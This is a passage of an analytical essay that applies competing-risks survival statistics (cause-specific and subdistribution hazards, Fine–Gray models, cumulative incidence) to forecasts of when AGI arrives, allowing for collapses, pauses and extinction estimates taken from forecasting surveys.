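With yearly hazards of 1% for AGI and 0.2% for collapse, the probability a that AGI arrives before a collapse is 83.3%. If the world recovers from half of all collapses, the probability E that AGI eventually arrives is 0.833/(1 − 0.167 × 0.5), or 90.9%. Coding every collapse as final would give 83.3%, more than seven points too low. The naive curve overstates the probability because it tends to 100%, as if the world recovered from every collapse.

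The error grows when collapse is more likely. With a collapse hazard of 1.5% a year, the earlier calculation gave AGI a 40% chance of arriving and no median date. If half of all collapses are recoverable, the chance rises to 57.1%, and because this is above 50%, there is a median date.

Recovery takes time, so it matters less for nearer dates. In the next table, the collapse hazard is again 0.2%, and the recoverable half of collapses last 50 years on average, with a constant yearly chance of recovery.

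| AGI by year | All collapses coded as final | Half recoverable | Naive curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 58.2% | 59.4% | 63.2% |
| 200 | 75.8% | 79.5% | 86.5% |
| 500 | 83.1% | 90.3% | 99.3% |
| Ever | 83.3% | 90.9% | 100% |

The correct figure lies between the other two in every row. Coding all collapses as final puts a 100-year forecast off by only 1.2 points, so the simpler model is probably good enough there. It is not good enough for estimating whether AGI will ever arrive.

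The weakest assumption is that a recovered world returns to its original state. The previous civilisation may have burned the easily reached coal and oil, making industry harder to rebuild, or left libraries and scrap metal that make it easier. If every rebuilt civilisation had a 50% chance of reaching AGI before the next collapse, instead of 83.3%, the long-run probability would fall only from 90.9% to 88.9%, because most of it comes from the first attempt. At the higher collapse hazard, where the first attempt has a 40% chance, the chances of rebuilt civilisations would matter far more.

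A modeller can represent such differences by giving each attempt its own waiting state, such as "waiting, never collapsed" and "waiting, rebuilt once". Putter and colleagues suggest the same approach for modelling breast cancer patients whose outlook depends on the order in which their tumours returned.

### A pause that may be lifted

A pause in AI development is also a state that a future can enter and leave. Take a run in which governments halt AI research in year 4 and lift the ban in year 9, and AGI arrives in year 15. It should enter the data as three periods:

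| From year | To year | State during the period | How the period ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | Research under way | Pause begins |
| 4 | 9 | Paused | Pause ends |
| 9 | 15 | Research under way | AGI arrives |

The run counts among those that could reach AGI through ongoing research in years 0 to 4 and 9 to 15, but not in between. If the simulation stops in year 7 instead, the second period ends with censoring, and the run's last observed state is a pause.

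Both shortcuts end the run in year 4, one by treating the pause as an event that prevents AGI and the other by treating it as censoring. A model with large hazards illustrates the errors they can cause. While research continues, AGI and a pause each have a hazard of 5% a year. A pause stops all progress and ends at a rate of 10% a year, so it lasts ten years on average. Governments can impose another one later.

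| AGI by year | Pause coded as permanent | Pause coded as a state that can end | Pause coded as censoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31.6% | 33.7% | 39.3% |
| 20 | 43.2% | 52.0% | 63.2% |
| 50 | 49.7% | 80.3% | 91.8% |

In this model, AGI always arrives eventually, and the median arrival time is just under 19 years from now. If the pause is coded as permanent, the cumulative incidence curve levels off at 50%. Coding the pause as censoring gives a median of 14 years, which is when AGI would have a 50% chance of having arrived if nobody ever paused.

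A model of real pauses would need more detail. If some companies or governments continue research in secret, the paused state needs its own AGI hazard, which a modeller can estimate by counting arrivals during pauses. If a ban comes with a review after two years, the chance that it ends depends on how long it has lasted. Putter and colleagues call a model "clock reset" if it measures time from entry into the current state, and "clock forward" if it measures time from entry into the initial state. If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, research may resume at a faster pace, so the model needs a separate state for the period after the pause.

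A permanent ban is a preventing event, but a simulation that stops in year 20 can't show which bans in force that year are permanent. In the example, 52.0% of futures have AGI by year 20, 29.5% have no AGI but research is under way, and 18.5% are in a pause. The forecaster should report the paused futures separately, because AGI can still arrive in all of them.

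## Cause-specific and subdistribution hazards as yearly rates of arrival

A forecaster who has the chance of AGI by every date can convert it into a yearly rate of arrival. The rate depends on whether its denominator still includes futures in which AGI can no longer arrive.

In the earlier simulation of 10,000 futures, the hazards are 1% a year for AGI and 0.2% for preventing events. At year 100, neither has happened in 3,012 futures, and a preventing event has come first in 1,165. Over the following year AGI arrives in about 30 futures, which is 1% of the 3,012 that could still get AGI and 0.72% of the 4,177 that don't have it.

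The 1% is the cause-specific hazard, λ₁. The 0.72% is the subdistribution hazard, written h₁ here. Let f₁(t) be the slope of the cumulative incidence function, meaning the share of all futures that reach AGI per year at time t. Then

λ₁(t) = f₁(t) / S(t)

h₁(t) = f₁(t) / (S(t) + F₂(t)) = f₁(t) / (1 − F₁(t)).

Both rates count the same arrivals. The denominator of λ₁ is the share of futures where neither event has happened, and the denominator of h₁ also includes the share where a preventing event came first. h₁ is called the subdistribution hazard because statisticians call F₁ a subdistribution, since it levels off below 100%.

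### One hazard or two

The earlier integral for F₁ needs the cause-specific hazards of both events. The subdistribution hazard of AGI is enough by itself:

F₁(t) = 1 − exp(−∫₀ᵗ h₁(s) ds).

This is the formula for the naive curve with h₁ in place of λ₁. It gives the right answer because h₁ is the rate at which the group of futures without AGI shrinks, and prevented futures never leave that group. *Multiple Imputation of Missing Covariates When Using the Fine–Gray Model* describes h₁ as the ordinary hazard of a waiting time that is infinite if a competing event comes first, which matches the earlier remedy of giving extinct futures an arrival date of "never". In the example, h₁ averages 0.873% a year over the first century, so the probability that AGI arrives within the century is 1 − exp(−0.873), or 58.2%.

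The shortcut saves less work than it seems to, because nobody can arrive at h₁ by thinking about AI research alone. Putter, Schumacher and van Houwelingen (2020), in *On the relation between the cause-specific hazard and the subdistribution rate*, write the link between the rates as

h₁(t) = r(t) λ₁(t), where r(t) = S(t) / (S(t) + F₂(t)).

The reduction factor r(t) is the share of futures without AGI at time t in which AGI could still arrive, so it already accounts for the risk of extinction.

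### A rate that falls while research keeps its pace

In the next table, AI research is as productive in year 500 as it is today.

| Year | Cause-specific hazard of AGI | Reduction factor | Subdistribution hazard of AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| 50 | 1% | 87.9% | 0.88% |
| 100 | 1% | 72.1% | 0.72% |
| 200 | 1% | 37.4% | 0.37% |
| 500 | 1% | 1.5% | 0.01% |

The last column falls only because prevented futures accumulate in the denominator. A commenter on the statistics-training site Statistical Horizons calls this decrease "artificial". A reader who saw a published rate of arrival fall from 1% to 0.72% could easily conclude that AI research was having difficulties.

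The subdistribution hazard can also rise without any change in research. The treaty halves the preventing hazard, which raises the chance of AGI by year 100 to 60.6%. It leaves the cause-specific hazard of AGI at 1% but raises the subdistribution hazard in year 100 from 0.72% to 0.85%.

h₁ is also awkward for forecasters who update as time passes. Suppose 50 years pass with neither AGI nor a preventing event. People then know they don't live in one of the futures where AGI was prevented, so those futures drop out of the denominator and h₁ rises from 0.88% back to 1%. The chance of AGI in the next 50 years is 37.6%, the same as for the first 50, but anyone who kept using the h₁ values from the original forecast would get 33.1%. Putter and colleagues consider the subdistribution hazard of no use for this kind of updating, since the reduction factor must be recalculated for every new starting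 date. The two cause-specific hazards can be reused unchanged.

Subdistribution hazards also can't be added together, as Djangang, Han and Sanyal (2025) point out in *Comparative Review of Modern Competing Risk Methods in High-dimensional Settings*. The cause-specific hazards of 1% and 0.2% add up to 1.2%, the rate at which either event ends the wait. In year 100 the subdistribution hazards are 0.72% for AGI and 0.07% for preventing events, but their total of 0.79% doesn't correspond to the rate of any event.

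### Six sevenths of a collapsed run

Keeping the prevented futures in the denominator takes some care when the inputs are simulation runs instead of known hazards. In the ten runs from the previous section, collapses came in years 5 and 12, and one run crashed in year 8.

Without the crash, the analyst could keep both collapsed runs in the count at full weight and do an ordinary Kaplan–Meier calculation. But the crash removed one of the seven runs still waiting, and it could not have removed the run that had collapsed in year 5. At full weight, that run would now represent too large a share of the futures without AGI, so the analyst reduces its weight to 6/7, the fraction of waiting runs left after the crash. The run that collapsed in year 12 had already survived the year when a crash was possible, so it keeps its full weight.

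| Year of AGI arrival | Runs still waiting | Collapsed runs, weighted | Total | Share without AGI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 90% |
| 6 | 8 | 1 | 9 | 80% |
| 10 | 6 | 0.86 | 6.86 | 68.3% |
| 15 | 4 | 1.86 | 5.86 | 56.7% |

Each arrival multiplies the share without AGI by 1 − 1/total. After year 15 the share is 56.7%, so the chance of AGI is 43.3%, the same as the Aalen–Johansen figure. *The importance of censoring in competing risks analysis of the subdistribution hazard* credits Geskus with showing that the two calculations agree in general. If both collapsed runs had full weight, the chance of AGI would be 42.9%.

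In year 10 of the runs, the estimated cause-specific hazard is 1/6, or 16.7%, and the estimated subdistribution hazard is 1/6.86, or 14.6%.

To get a single yearly rate for the whole period, Nabi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Average Cause-Specific Hazard*, propose dividing the cumulative incidence by the average time that cases spend free of any event. The ten runs spend an estimated average of 12.7 of the 20 years waiting, so the average rate of arrival is 43.3% divided by 12.7, or 3.4% per year of waiting. For collapse it is 1.7%. Dividing the number of arrivals by the observed years of waiting gives a similar figure here, but when hazards vary over time, that figure depends on when runs dropped out.

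### What Fine and Gray wanted

Statisticians mostly meet the subdistribution hazard through a regression model. Fine and Gray (1999), in *A proportional hazards model for the subdistribution of a competing risk*, complained that the cause-specific hazard has no direct interpretation as a probability of the event, while doctors had begun to use cumulative incidence because it was easier to explain. Their model is

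h₁(t | x) = h₀(t) exp(βx).

Here x describes a patient or a future. It could be 1 if there is a treaty and 0 if there isn't, in which case h₀ is the rate without a treaty, and the treaty multiplies that rate by exp(β). Because F₁ depends only on h₁, a positive β means a higher chance of the event at every date. If exp(β) were 1.5, the chance of no AGI by year 100 would fall from 0.418 to 0.418 to the power of 1.5, which is 0.270. The chance of AGI would rise from 58.2% to 73.0%.

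A higher cause-specific hazard of AGI does not guarantee a higher chance of AGI by a given year. Suppose that an arms race raises the hazard of AGI from 1% to 1.2% a year and the hazard of an event that prevents AGI from 0.2% to 1%. AGI research goes faster, yet the chance of AGI by year 100 falls to 48.5%, because the preventing event is more likely to happen before the research succeeds.

The Fine–Gray model counts patients who have died as still at risk. Putter and colleagues report that most people find this unnatural, and they agree that the subdistribution hazard violates Andersen and Keiding's three principles. They nevertheless defend the model's estimates. When the covariate x sorts patients into groups, an analyst can get exactly the same coefficient β using only the patients who are still at risk, by adjusting for each group's reduction factor. Including the dead in the denominator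 therefore does not distort the estimate.

### A cause of extinction that seems to slow AI

The more serious complaint is about causes. In a post on Statistical Horizons, the sociologist and statistician Paul Allison tested the method on 10,000 simulated cases with two competing events. Factor X hastened only event A, and factor Z hastened only event B. X and Z were correlated, but Z had no effect on A.

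Allison fitted a Fine–Gray model and a Cox model, the standard regression for hazards. The Cox model, which treated competing events as censoring, gave a coefficient of −0.009 for the effect of Z on event A, close to the true value of zero. The Fine–Gray model gave −0.214, as if each standard deviation of Z cut the rate of A by about a fifth. Z had only made event B happen sooner, which left fewer cases in which A could happen.

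If A is AGI, B is extinction and Z is international tension that has no influence on AI research, the Fine–Gray model would associate tension with a lower rate of AGI. This association correctly describes how often AGI arrives, but it would be badly misleading to interpret it as an effect of tension on research.

Another example on the same page has a treatment that triples the hazards of both events. In the AGI case, this would raise the AGI hazard from 1% to 3% and the preventing hazard from 0.2% to 0.6%. The cause-specific ratio stays at 3. The subdistribution ratio starts at 3, falls to 1 by about year 80, and is 0.6 in year 100, even though the chance of AGI by then has risen from 58% to 81%. Because both events happen three times as fast, most futures have already reached AGI by year 100, and most of the rest have been prevented from reaching it.

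Real patients show the same pattern. Putter and colleagues analysed 1,835 adults who had received transplants for chronic myeloid leukaemia. Compared with low-risk patients, high-risk patients had about 3.1 times the cause-specific hazard of relapse but only 1.9 times the subdistribution hazard. Their hazard of dying without relapsing was also about 3.3 times as high, and these deaths kept many of them from ever having a relapse. A biologist would probably want the cause-specific ratio, while the subdistribution ratio is closer to the difference a hospital would see in its relapse counts.

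Allison accepts that Fine and Gray never promised causal estimates and that their model may be useful for prediction. But a reader of Allison's post notes that if a forecaster uses a separate Fine–Gray model for every event, the predicted probabilities can add up to more than 100%. Putting both cause-specific hazards into one integral avoids this.

The Cox model can also give biased estimates when a hidden factor influences both events. When Allison added such a factor, the Cox estimate for Z moved from −0.009 to −0.067, which was large enough to look like a real effect. The Fine–Gray estimate was even further off, at −0.185.

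### A subsidy that appears to backfire

Young and colleagues warn that comparisons of hazards are not in general causal effects, whichever hazard the analyst chooses. A hazard describes only the cases that have lasted until a given moment, and the treatment may have changed which cases those are.

Suppose there are no preventing events, and that AGI is easy to build in half of all futures, with a hazard of 10% a year, and hard in the other half, with a hazard of 1% a year. A research subsidy doubles both hazards for ten years and then ends. Just after it ends, the average hazard among futures still without AGI is 2.3% a year. Without the subsidy, it would be 3.6% at the same time.

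These rates misleadingly make the subsidy look harmful to AI research because it brought AGI early in many of the easy futures, and the remaining futures are mostly hard. The probabilities are a better guide to its effect, since the chance of AGI by year 10 is 52% with the subsidy and 36% without it.

The problem remains when the model includes events that prevent AGI. A modeller who knows in which simulated futures AGI is easy to build can compare hazards within each type of future and will find the correct factor of two. Nobody can do this for the actual world, where how hard AGI is to build is one of the main things people disagree about. This is a good reason to judge a policy by probabilities, even if they are calculated from cause-specific hazards.

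### When the choice makes little difference

All of this would matter less if the two methods usually gave similar answers, and in heart-disease trials they do. Wang and Du (2026), in *Competing Risk Analysis in Cardiovascular Outcome Trials*, simulated trials of 500 patients each, with three to five years of follow-up. Heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths, the events of interest, occurred at about 3.5% a year without treatment, and the drug cut their underlying rate by 20%. Wang and Du, who both work for the drug company Eli Lilly, then varied three things:

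- the rate of death from other causes, from 0.5% to 5% a year
- the drug's effect on those deaths, from halving their rate to raising it by half
- the correlation between the two kinds of event, from none to strong

This produced 528 scenarios, each with 2,000 simulated trials. When deaths from other causes ran at about 1% a year, the Cox and Fine–Gray models gave nearly identical hazard ratios, regardless of the strength of the correlation or the drug's effect on those deaths. At rates up to 2% a year, the ratios typically differed by less than 0.02. They diverged substantially only at 5% a year, and only if the drug affected the two kinds of event very differently.

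In REWIND, a real trial that followed 9,901 people with diabetes for a median of 5.4 years, about 1% a year died of non-cardiovascular causes. The Cox and Fine–Gray ratios for the main outcome were again close, at 0.88 and 0.89.

The models can agree without having found the drug's underlying effect. With strong correlation and a competing rate of 5%, the Cox estimate ranged from about 0.47 to 1.05 depending on the drug's effect on other deaths, although the underlying ratio was always 0.80. For this reason, Wang and Du object to the common practice of running a Fine–Gray model as a robustness check on a Cox model. The two models estimate different quantities, so a difference between their results doesn't show that either is fragile.

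The reassuring 1% does not carry over to AGI, because the gap depends on how many cases a competing event has removed, and a century is much longer than a drug trial. At Wang and Du's 1% rate, the reduction factor is about 95% after five years. In the AGI example, a preventing hazard of 0.2% a year brings it down to 95% after about 24 years. At their 5% rate, it is 76% after five years, a level the AGI example reaches in just under 90 years. A forecast for the next century at 0.2% a year is therefore closer to their most extreme scenarios than to a typical heart trial.

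For someone who expects AGI soon, the subdistribution hazard stays close to the cause-specific hazard. If the cause-specific hazard is 20% a year for AGI and 0.2% a year for events that would prevent it, the subdistribution hazard for AGI after five years is 19.7% a year.

### Explaining an arrival and judging a policy

Medical researchers mostly agree on when to use each type of hazard ratio. *Standard and competing risk analysis of the effect of albuminuria* recommends cause-specific hazard ratios for studying whether an exposure causes a disease, and subdistribution hazard ratios for measuring how much disease there is or predicting who will get it.

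A forecaster who wants to explain how AGI comes about should use the cause-specific hazards of both events, because each can be modelled from its own causes. Chips, algorithms and researchers go into λ₁, and wars and pandemics go into λ₂. If new evidence changes one hazard, the forecaster can often leave the other alone. The subdistribution hazard depends on both sets of causes, so a change in it could come from either.

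A policy's total effect on AGI is the change it makes to the actual chance of arrival, by whatever route. Of the two rates, only the subdistribution hazard summarises this effect in one number. The next table compares the treaty with a permanent research subsidy that raises the AGI hazard by 7%.

| | No policy | Treaty | Subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause-specific hazard of AGI | 1% | 1% | 1.07% |
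| Cause-specific hazard of preventing events | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Average subdistribution hazard of AGI over 100 years | 0.87% | 0.93% | 0.93% |
| AGI by year 100 | 58.2% | 60.6% | 60.6% |
| Preventing event first by year 100 | 11.6% | 6.1% | 11.3% |

The treaty and the subsidy have the same total effect on AGI as measured by the subdistribution hazard, but the treaty nearly halves the chance that a preventing event comes first, while the subsidy barely changes it. Young and colleagues recommend reporting a treatment's effect on the competing event alongside its effect on the main one. In their prostate cancer data, 26 of the 125 men on high-dose estrogen died of the cancer and 63 of other causes, compared with 35 and 54 of the 127 men on placebo. The estrogen group had fewer cancer deaths, but 89 men died in each group.

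Even for a policy's total effect, the probabilities are usually a better choice than a Fine–Gray ratio. The Fine–Gray model assumes that a policy multiplies the subdistribution hazard by the same factor at all times, but the treaty has no effect on that hazard at the start, raises it by 17% in year 100 and raises it by 54% in year 200. Any single ratio would therefore depend on how many years the analyst included. Saying that the treaty raises the chance of AGI within 100 years from 58.2% to 60.6% requires no such assumption, and a reader can understand it without knowing what a subdistribution is.

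## How large the overstatement is

The 2018 meta-analysis *Kaplan-Meier survival analysis overestimates cumulative incidence of health-related events* covers 77 medical studies that used both Kaplan–Meier and the cumulative incidence function where competing events were possible. Of these, 55 had enough data to pool. On average, the Kaplan–Meier estimate was 1.41 times the cumulative incidence, so a true risk of 20% would be estimated as 28%. Among studies with high rates of competing events, the ratio was 2.36.

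Dividing an AGI forecast by 1.41 would be a mistake, though. No probability exceeds 100%, so if the actual chance of AGI is 80%, the naive curve can be at most 1.25 times as high. The pooled studies may also be unrepresentative, since researchers are more likely to calculate both figures when they expect a difference. The overstatement grows with the number of competing events per event of interest. This is the most useful result for AGI because a forecaster can estimate that ratio for AGI too.

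The overstatement also grows with time. In *Influence of Competing Risks on Estimates of Recurrence Risk*, Saleh, Nadler and colleagues (2020) studied pooled analyses of breast cancer trials. Without individual patient records, they used a formula to predict the cumulative incidence from the published Kaplan–Meier figure and the share of events that were competing events. The overstatement was 2.2% of the Kaplan–Meier figure in years 0 to 4 of follow-up and 18.9% beyond ten years, by which time many more women had died of other causes. In the example with hazards of 1% a year for AGI and 0.2% for preventing events, the overstatement is 1% of the naive figure in year 10, 8% in year 100 and 16% in year 500.

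### An upper limit on the gap

A forecaster can put a limit on the error without knowing the whole curve. The integrals for the naive curve and for F₁ differ only by the factor exp(−Λ₂(u)), which for any date u up to t is at least exp(−Λ₂(t)). F₁(t) is therefore at least the naive probability times exp(−Λ₂(t)), which means that

naive curve − F₁(t) ≤ naive curve × (1 − exp(−Λ₂(t))).

If the dates of AGI and of a preventing event are independent, the last factor is the chance that a preventing event would happen by t if AGI didn't come first. If a forecaster puts that chance at 1%, the correction can lower the naive figure by at most 1% of its value, so a naive 60% can't fall below 59.4%.

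The next table applies this to a fast case, with an AGI hazard of 14% a year and a naive median about five years away, and to the slow case, with a hazard of 1% a year.

| AGI hazard | Preventing hazard | Forecast for | Naive curve | Actual chance | Upper limit on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14% | 0.2% | Year 10 | 75.3% | 74.8% | 1.5 points |
| 14% | 5% | Year 10 | 75.3% | 62.7% | 29.6 points |
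| 1% | 0.2% | Year 10 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 0.2 points |
| 1% | 0.2% | Year 100 | 63.2% | 58.2% | 11.5 points |

The actual gap is between about two-fifths and one half of the limit in every row. The limit includes all futures in which both dates fall before t, but the naive curve is wrong only in those where the preventing event comes first.

In the first row, the correction is about half a percentage point and moves the median by less than two weeks. Lowering the AGI hazard from 14% to 13% would reduce the year-10 figure by much more, 2.6 points, and nobody knows the hazard that precisely. In the second row, the correction is nearly 13 points and moves the median by a year.

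The naive estimate also stays accurate over long periods in the fast case, because preventing events have little time to happen before AGI arrives. With a preventing hazard of 0.2%, the chance that AGI ever arrives is 98.6% if the AGI hazard is 14%, compared with 83.3% if it is 1%.

### Danger that comes with AGI

To use the limit, a forecaster needs the probability of an event that would prevent AGI from arriving. The best-known estimates of "p(doom)", the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI, are mostly unsuitable because the people who give them usually have in mind AI at least as capable as AGI. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists estimates of around 20% from Elon Musk, 10–25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10–20% from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, though Hinton calls such numbers wild guesses. If AGI arrives in 2032 and kills everyone in 2035,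 the cumulative incidence function still counts that future as an arrival in 2032.

A survey of AI safety leaders shows how easy this mistake is to make. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25%. The median year by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving was 2033. The survey defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy.

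If the 25% were the chance that AGI never arrives, the AGI curve would be capped at 75%, and the hazard of events that prevent AGI would have to be a third of the AGI hazard. A median of 2033 implies an AGI hazard of roughly 10% a year, so the preventing hazard would be about 3.3% a year. Few of the respondents can have believed this, because it implies about a one-in-five chance that, if AGI did not come first, something else would permanently prevent it by 2033.

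The organisers didn't ask how much of the risk came before AGI, and at least one respondent was thinking mainly of indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse. Still, respondents who expected AGI sooner tended to give a higher risk, though the correlation was weak (−0.25). If the risk came mainly from events before AGI, we would expect the opposite, because a later arrival leaves more time for them.

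The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, offers a more direct test. According to Hadshar, who wrote up its AI forecasts with the institute, superforecasters who answered a follow-up survey had earlier given a median probability of 0.225% for extinction caused by AI by 2100. When the survey told them to assume AGI by 2070, their median for extinction by 2100 was 1%. In their view, AGI's arrival adds a good deal of risk, which cannot prevent that arrival because it comes afterward.

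Some AI catastrophes do compete with AGI. If a less capable system helped somebody build a pathogen that ended civilisation, AGI would never arrive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) thinks systems close to AGI might make the world more dangerous by spreading the ability to make bioweapons or by raising the stakes enough to trigger a major war. A forecaster should therefore sort catastrophes by whether they come before or after AGI, since AI could cause both kinds.

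### Estimates of catastrophe from other causes

Most published estimates sort risks by cause, so a forecaster has to start with the non-AI risks and treat them as an approximation. The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000. These were the superforecasters' median estimates for extinction by 2100:

| Cause | Probability by 2100 |
|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% |
| Nuclear war | 0.074% |
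| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.0043% |
| Any cause (a separate question) | 1% |

The named causes other than AI add up to 0.09%, but subtracting the AI figure from the total leaves 0.62%. Some of the difference may come from causes that aren't on the list, and some arises because medians from different questions can't simply be added or subtracted. The higher figure is safer to use here, and it corresponds to a hazard of about 0.008% a year.

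*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that experts were more worried, with a median forecast of 6% for extinction from any cause by 2100. AI specialists gave 3% for extinction caused by AI. Subtracting that would leave 3% for other causes, or about 0.04% a year.

These groups also forecast AGI, so the limit can be applied to those forecasts. In Hadshar's summary of the tournament's AI timelines, superforecasters gave a 75% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI exists, and experts gave 85%. If these figures had come from a naive curve, correcting them would lower the superforecasters' figure by at most half a percentage point and the experts' by at most 2.6 percentage points.

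It is hard to say which group to trust. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that neither group changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. The two groups were also about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. People are also bad at expressing very small probabilities. When the organisers asked members of the public about extinction in odds instead of percentages, the answers were about a million times lower. Professional forecasters are probably less sensitive to wording, but it would be unwise to treat 0.008% as more than a rough guess.

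Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives newer figures for a less severe catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert in its May and June 2026 survey gave a 15% chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 from any cause and a 10% chance of one caused by AI, which leaves roughly 5% for all other causes. The experts disagreed about whether this split makes sense, since some thought AI was becoming so entangled with other dangers that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it.

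Most disasters of that size would delay AGI rather than prevent it. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 4% chance of a nuclear catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100, more than 50 times their figure for nuclear extinction. Metaculus users also expect humanity to survive much larger losses. On a related question listed beside jzima's, they gave a 22% chance that extinction would follow within 20 years if the population fell below 400 million, a loss of about 95%.

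A collapse after which nobody ever rebuilds an advanced economy would prevent AGI without killing everyone, but none of these surveys included a direct question about it. Its probability should be below the 5% for non-AI catastrophes, assuming such a collapse would kill at least a tenth of humanity.

Metaculus users gave a 1% chance of extinction by 2100, but the figure is of limited use because much of it probably reflects extinction after AGI. The only key factor listed on the question page is AI smarter than humans with the goal of wiping them out.

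### Models of a world waiting for superintelligence

Researchers who study when superintelligence *should* arrive also need to estimate the rate of other dangers, because humanity remains exposed to them during any delay. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) distinguishes state risks, such as asteroids and nuclear war, which build up for as long as the world remains vulnerable, from step risks, which come with a particular event, such as the invention of a dangerous technology.

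McAleese takes the sizes of these risks from *The Precipice*, a 2020 book by the philosopher Toby Ord, and estimates that state risks add up to 0.003% a year. Step risks from technologies other than AI, mainly engineered pandemics and unforeseen dangers, add up to about 8% over the century. Ord's estimates cover any permanent destruction of humanity's potential, including collapses without recovery. They may also include a few outcomes that would still allow AGI.

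The constant hazards used here fit state risks well but step risks less well, because step risks may be low now and jump when somebody invents the technology. The 8% does, however, come to about 0.08% a year if spread evenly over 100 years. The next table shows how each estimate changes the chance of AGI.

| Preventing events included | Rate per year | AGI by year 10, fast case | AGI by year 100, slow case |
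|---|---|---|---|
| None (naive curve) | 0% | 75.3% | 63.2% |
| McAleese's state risks | 0.003% | 75.3% | 63.1% |
| Superforecasters' non-AI extinction risk | 0.008% | 75.3% | 63.0% |
| Experts' non-AI extinction risk | 0.04% | 75.2% | 62.2% |
| All non-AI catastrophes in the 2026 survey | 0.07% | 75.1% | 61.4% |
| Ord's step risks other than AI | 0.08% | 75.1% | 61.1% |
| Earlier example | 0.2% | 74.8% | 58.2% |

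Every published estimate is well below the 0.2% used in the earlier example. Even in the slow case, none of them lowers a 100-year forecast by more than about two percentage points.

McAleese uses these rates to judge whether a delay is worthwhile. If a year of extra safety research lowers the risk from superintelligence by one percentage point, that reduction is about 300 times as large as a year of state risk. The step risks make a long delay harder to justify, because an aligned superintelligence could help humanity survive other dangerous inventions.

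Bostrom's model looks similar but has a much higher background rate of 2.5% a year. This is the death rate of individual people, who have about 40 years left on average. Using it as the hazard of a preventing event would be a serious error, because when one person dies, others continue the research.

For a person who wonders whether they will live to see AGI, however, 2.5% is roughly the right competing hazard. In the fast case, they have a 69% chance of seeing AGI within ten years, compared with 75.3% on the naive curve. In the slow case, their chance of ever seeing it is only 29%, even though AGI would very likely arrive eventually.

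### Short timelines and permanent halts

Someone who expects AGI within a few years can reasonably ignore the correction for extinction. On the estimates above, the correction is at most about a quarter of a percentage point by year 10 in the fast case, and a small disagreement about how to define AGI would matter more.

The correction is also modest for people with longer timelines. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts' median date of 2050 was conditional on that agreement, so their unconditional chance of AGI by 2050 was closer to 40%. An AGI hazard of 2.1% a year roughly matches both figures. Adding Ord's 0.08% a year would lower the chance of AGI by 2100 by less than two points. The condition has a much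 larger effect, raising the 2050 figure from 40% to 50%. Estimates of extinction are far too low to explain the remaining 20%, so most of it must come from people who doubt that AGI is feasible this century.

One good objection to ignoring the correction altogether is that forecasters with early medians often have long tails. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving after 2195. At Ord's rate, a preventing event has about a one-in-eight chance of happening before then, so a noticeable part of that 10% belongs under "never". This would change the total by only a percentage point or two, and it matters mainly to someone who asks whether AGI will ever arrive.

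The other, more serious objection is that governments could stop AGI permanently without anybody dying, which estimates of catastrophe leave out. Political intervention also seems far more likely than extinction. In the 2026 survey on major risks, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Such a restriction would fall far short of a permanent worldwide ban, and development could continue in private. But if even one in a hundred of these restrictions led to a permanent ban, that would add about 0.1% a year, which is more than Ord's estimate for other technologies.

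Bostrom describes how a short moratorium might become permanent. If one company pauses while it is ahead, the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A strictly enforced international ban has no such limit, because development can't continue anywhere. The people in charge might also keep postponing the launch. If they are always fairly young and healthy, they can always expect to gain from waiting a few more decades, and by then a new group with the same reasons may have replaced them. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent such endless delay, but is more concerned about it if a single body controls the timing.

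These are reasons to take a permanent halt seriously, but they don't come close to justifying the rate of 5% a year used in the table of fast and slow cases. With no chance of AGI arriving first, that rate would mean a 39% chance of a permanent halt within ten years. To halt AGI permanently, a ban would have to cover every country capable of building it and outlast every government that signed it. A pause that governments later lift can easily make a 2035 forecast wrong, but it belongs in the model as a delay.

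For the correction to reach five percentage points, the annual hazard of events that permanently prevent AGI has to be about 1.8% in the fast case over ten years, 0.24% with the expert panel's timelines up to 2100, and 0.2% in the slow case over a century. Each rate implies about a one-in-six chance that a preventing event would happen by the forecast date if AGI didn't come first. Estimates for extinction and collapse from other causes range from under 1% to about 8% over roughly a century. To reach one in six, a forecaster would have to think that a permanent political halt is at least as likely as all those catastrophes together.

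## Stating an AGI forecast when other events can come first

"There is an 80% chance of AGI by 2035" could be an actual chance, a conditional probability or a net probability. A reader who thinks governments may permanently ban advanced AI needs to know which, because only the actual chance already allows for a ban. The milestone can be unclear too. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that people who discuss AI timelines may mean the time until a system with certain abilities exists, the time until it affects the physical world, or the time until humans can no longer change course.

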